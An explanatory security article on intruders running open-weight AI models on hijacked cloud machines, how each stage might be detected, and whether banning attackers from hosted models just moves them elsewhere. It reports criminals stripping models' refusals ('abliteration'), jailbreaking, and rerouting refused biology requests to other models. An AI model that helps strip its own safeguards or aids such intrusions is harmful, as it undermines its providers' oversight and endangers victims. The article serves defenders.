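**Cloud entry** can go unnoticed for a long time. CyberScoop reports that the group UNC6508 broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and stayed active there until it was discovered in November 2025. The group got into organisations through REDCap, a web application for managing research data, and installed a backdoor that survived software upgrades. It sent its traffic through computers in the United States, so a rule that flags foreign logins would have been little help.

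**The quota request** is a better place to stop the attack, because the attacker has to ask the cloud company for a higher quota. An attacker who doesn't get it may have to settle for a much weaker model, because larger models need more processors. The memory needed for a model's parameters is roughly their number multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 70 GB and just fits on one processor with 80 GB. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 500 GB, or at least seven such processors.

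Asking for reasons on a form would work no better here than it did for hosted models, so the cloud company would have to contact the account's owner.

**Machine creation** appears in the same activity log as other changes to the account. An administrator can prevent this stage by forbidding machines with graphics processors across the organisation, just as they can forbid hosted AI services that nobody uses. The attacker can avoid both this stage and the quota request by taking over a machine that already has graphics processors.

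**The model download** is easy to miss. At ten gigabits a second, a 500 GB model arrives in about seven minutes. Companies worried about theft mostly watch for large amounts of data leaving their network, not entering it. The download also looks ordinary to the site that supplies the model, because the file is available to everyone. An attacker can also bring a copy from elsewhere or use a model the victim has already installed.

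The sustained load is the hardest stage for attackers to avoid, because a large model uses processors heavily when it answers many questions. But the owner has to recognise that the load comes from an intruder. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) points out that research organisations already use so much computing power that they may overlook an intruder's share. A $1,200 daily charge would stand out at a company that normally spends $1,000 a day on its cloud account, but would add only about 1% to the bill of a university that spends $100,000 a day.

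Ticong therefore recommends tracing every unexplained machine or rise in cost to an approved project and a known user. This check works even where normal load is high, as long as the organisation keeps a reliable list of projects.

The load may also be too brief for a daily check to catch in time. In another intrusion in Google's report, a criminal used a hijacked cloud environment and an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. ITPro adds that working from the victim's cloud let the attacker send traffic from legitimate addresses. Usage figures read the next morning would have helped with the clean-up but come too late to stop the campaign.

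### What an investigator loses without a provider

If the 2025 espionage group had run an open-weight model on a stolen machine, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine and could not have warned the victims. The cloud company that supplies the machine can suspend it if it has a reason to, but it normally does not read what its customers process, and a model helping an attacker looks much like one sorting medical images.

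The stolen machine may hold the best remaining record of the attacker's requests. An owner who deletes the machine as soon as it appears on the bill could destroy that record, so it is worth copying the disk first. Ticong advises revoking sessions and replacing exposed credentials before removing the attacker's machines. Otherwise the attacker can start new ones. The owner also has to remove any scheduled jobs and administrator accounts the attacker created.

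### Bitsight's count of forum posts

UNC6508 is a single case, but research by the security company Bitsight suggests that criminals more generally are turning to open-weight models. Bitsight examined thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek "climbed sharply", according to Help Net Security. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members removed the models' refusals themselves, a process they call abliteration.

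The posts show growing interest, but they are weak evidence that criminals have stopped using hosted models. Discussion of AI in general grew by 45% on the same forums, so mentions of most models would probably have risen anyway. Jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and mentions of it grew by about three-quarters. People who had moved to models without refusals would have little need for jailbreaks.

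Someone who mentions DeepSeek may also be using it through a hosted service. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, and resellers pool keys to that service too. On the forums Bitsight studied, a reseller called CloseRouter offered GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% below the official price of $1.12. That discount is close to the largest ones on stolen access to closed models. CloseRouter's customers don't run the open-weight model themselves, so a provider or reseller can still see their requests.

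Forum posts are also a poor guide to what people do. Bitsight researcher Stevens writes in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that much of the early talk about jailbreaks was unverified and that the methods often failed. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% in the 16-forum study, but Bitsight thinks police action and moves to private channels explain part of the fall.

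Forum posts could instead understate how many criminals run AI tools on their own machines. The security company Flashpoint says that criminals increasingly do this and therefore depend less on public forums. If so, those who have switched most completely may post least. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most forum members want to get more out of existing models and tools, because building their own is slower, more expensive and less reliable. That is evidence against a rush to build criminal AI systems, but it is also consistent with criminals downloading existing open-weight models.

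Incident reports would be better evidence of how often attackers run their own models than even a large number of posts. Investigators could measure this if they routinely recorded whether they found a model on a compromised machine, and which one. Google's observation is of this kind, so it is better evidence than Bitsight's trend, despite the doubt over UNC6508's role.

### Does blocking hosted models only move attackers elsewhere?

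If a banned attacker can download a similar model the same day, the ban achieves little. It may also do harm, because the provider can no longer watch the attacker and nobody warns the victims. One operator in Anthropic's September report sent other companies' models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, so some users do switch models when one refuses.

UNC6508 is a weak example of a group turning to its own models because a provider had banned it, since no one has reported that this was the reason. Google says the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including running open models locally, so it may have wanted both hosted and local models from the start.

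The counterargument is that open-weight models are less capable than the closed models they replace. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber ability, which matters most to an intruder, at six to seven months. The gap in general ability is smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Both estimates compare the best models of each kind, but an attacker with one stolen graphics processor can't run the largest open-weight models and is further behind than either figure suggests.

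A six-month delay helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the newest models can find, but it does not keep any ability from attackers for long. The espionage group used the version of Claude available in September 2025. If downloadable models were also six to seven months behind in cybersecurity at that time, they matched it in March or April 2026. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google has not seen a completely automated hacking campaign, so people still have to do what the models can't, though they will have less to do with each new release.

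The gap also depends on how well providers stop distillation. Several of the labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities publish open-weight models. If the accusations are right, each successful campaign brings these free models closer in ability to the ones providers are trying to protect.

Running a model also takes time and money that using a stolen API key does not. The attacker has to find machines, get the quota, install the model and keep the owner from noticing. A group that can stay inside a university's network for two years can probably manage this, but a petty criminal may prefer to pay a reseller. The victim pays for the stolen computing power, but each stolen machine gives someone another chance to discover the break-in. An attacker can avoid some of this work by using one of the thousands of Ollama servers that owners have left open, though these seldom have the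 processors to run the largest models.

Many buyers on the criminal market still seem to find hosted models worth paying for. Mitchell reports that demand for stolen accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools rose sharply in 2026, even as prices went up. Buyers would have little reason to pay more if a free model served them equally well. However, many of them are developers looking for a bargain, so the prices are weaker evidence about people who break into computers. In the same period, Google also caught state-linked groups using or trying to use Gemini, including one linked to China that wanted to automate its search for weaknesses in others' networks.

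Whether a ban is worthwhile therefore depends on two quantities: the share of blocked attackers who switch, and how much of their former harm they can still do. Suppose that 60% switch and that each then does half as much damage. The ban has prevented 70% of the harm, since

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

remains. If 95% switch and keep 90% of their ability, about 86% remains, and the provider may have given up its view of the attackers for very little. Nobody has measured either quantity. The second case is a fair description of a patient intelligence service with its own engineers, and the first is closer to a criminal who has been relying on someone else's API key.

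The ban may also push some people to switch from stolen accounts to open-weight models on their own computers, which would be harmless. Most of the requests that Permiso and Sysdig recorded on stolen accounts were for role-play, and the account owners would no longer be paying for those users' requests.
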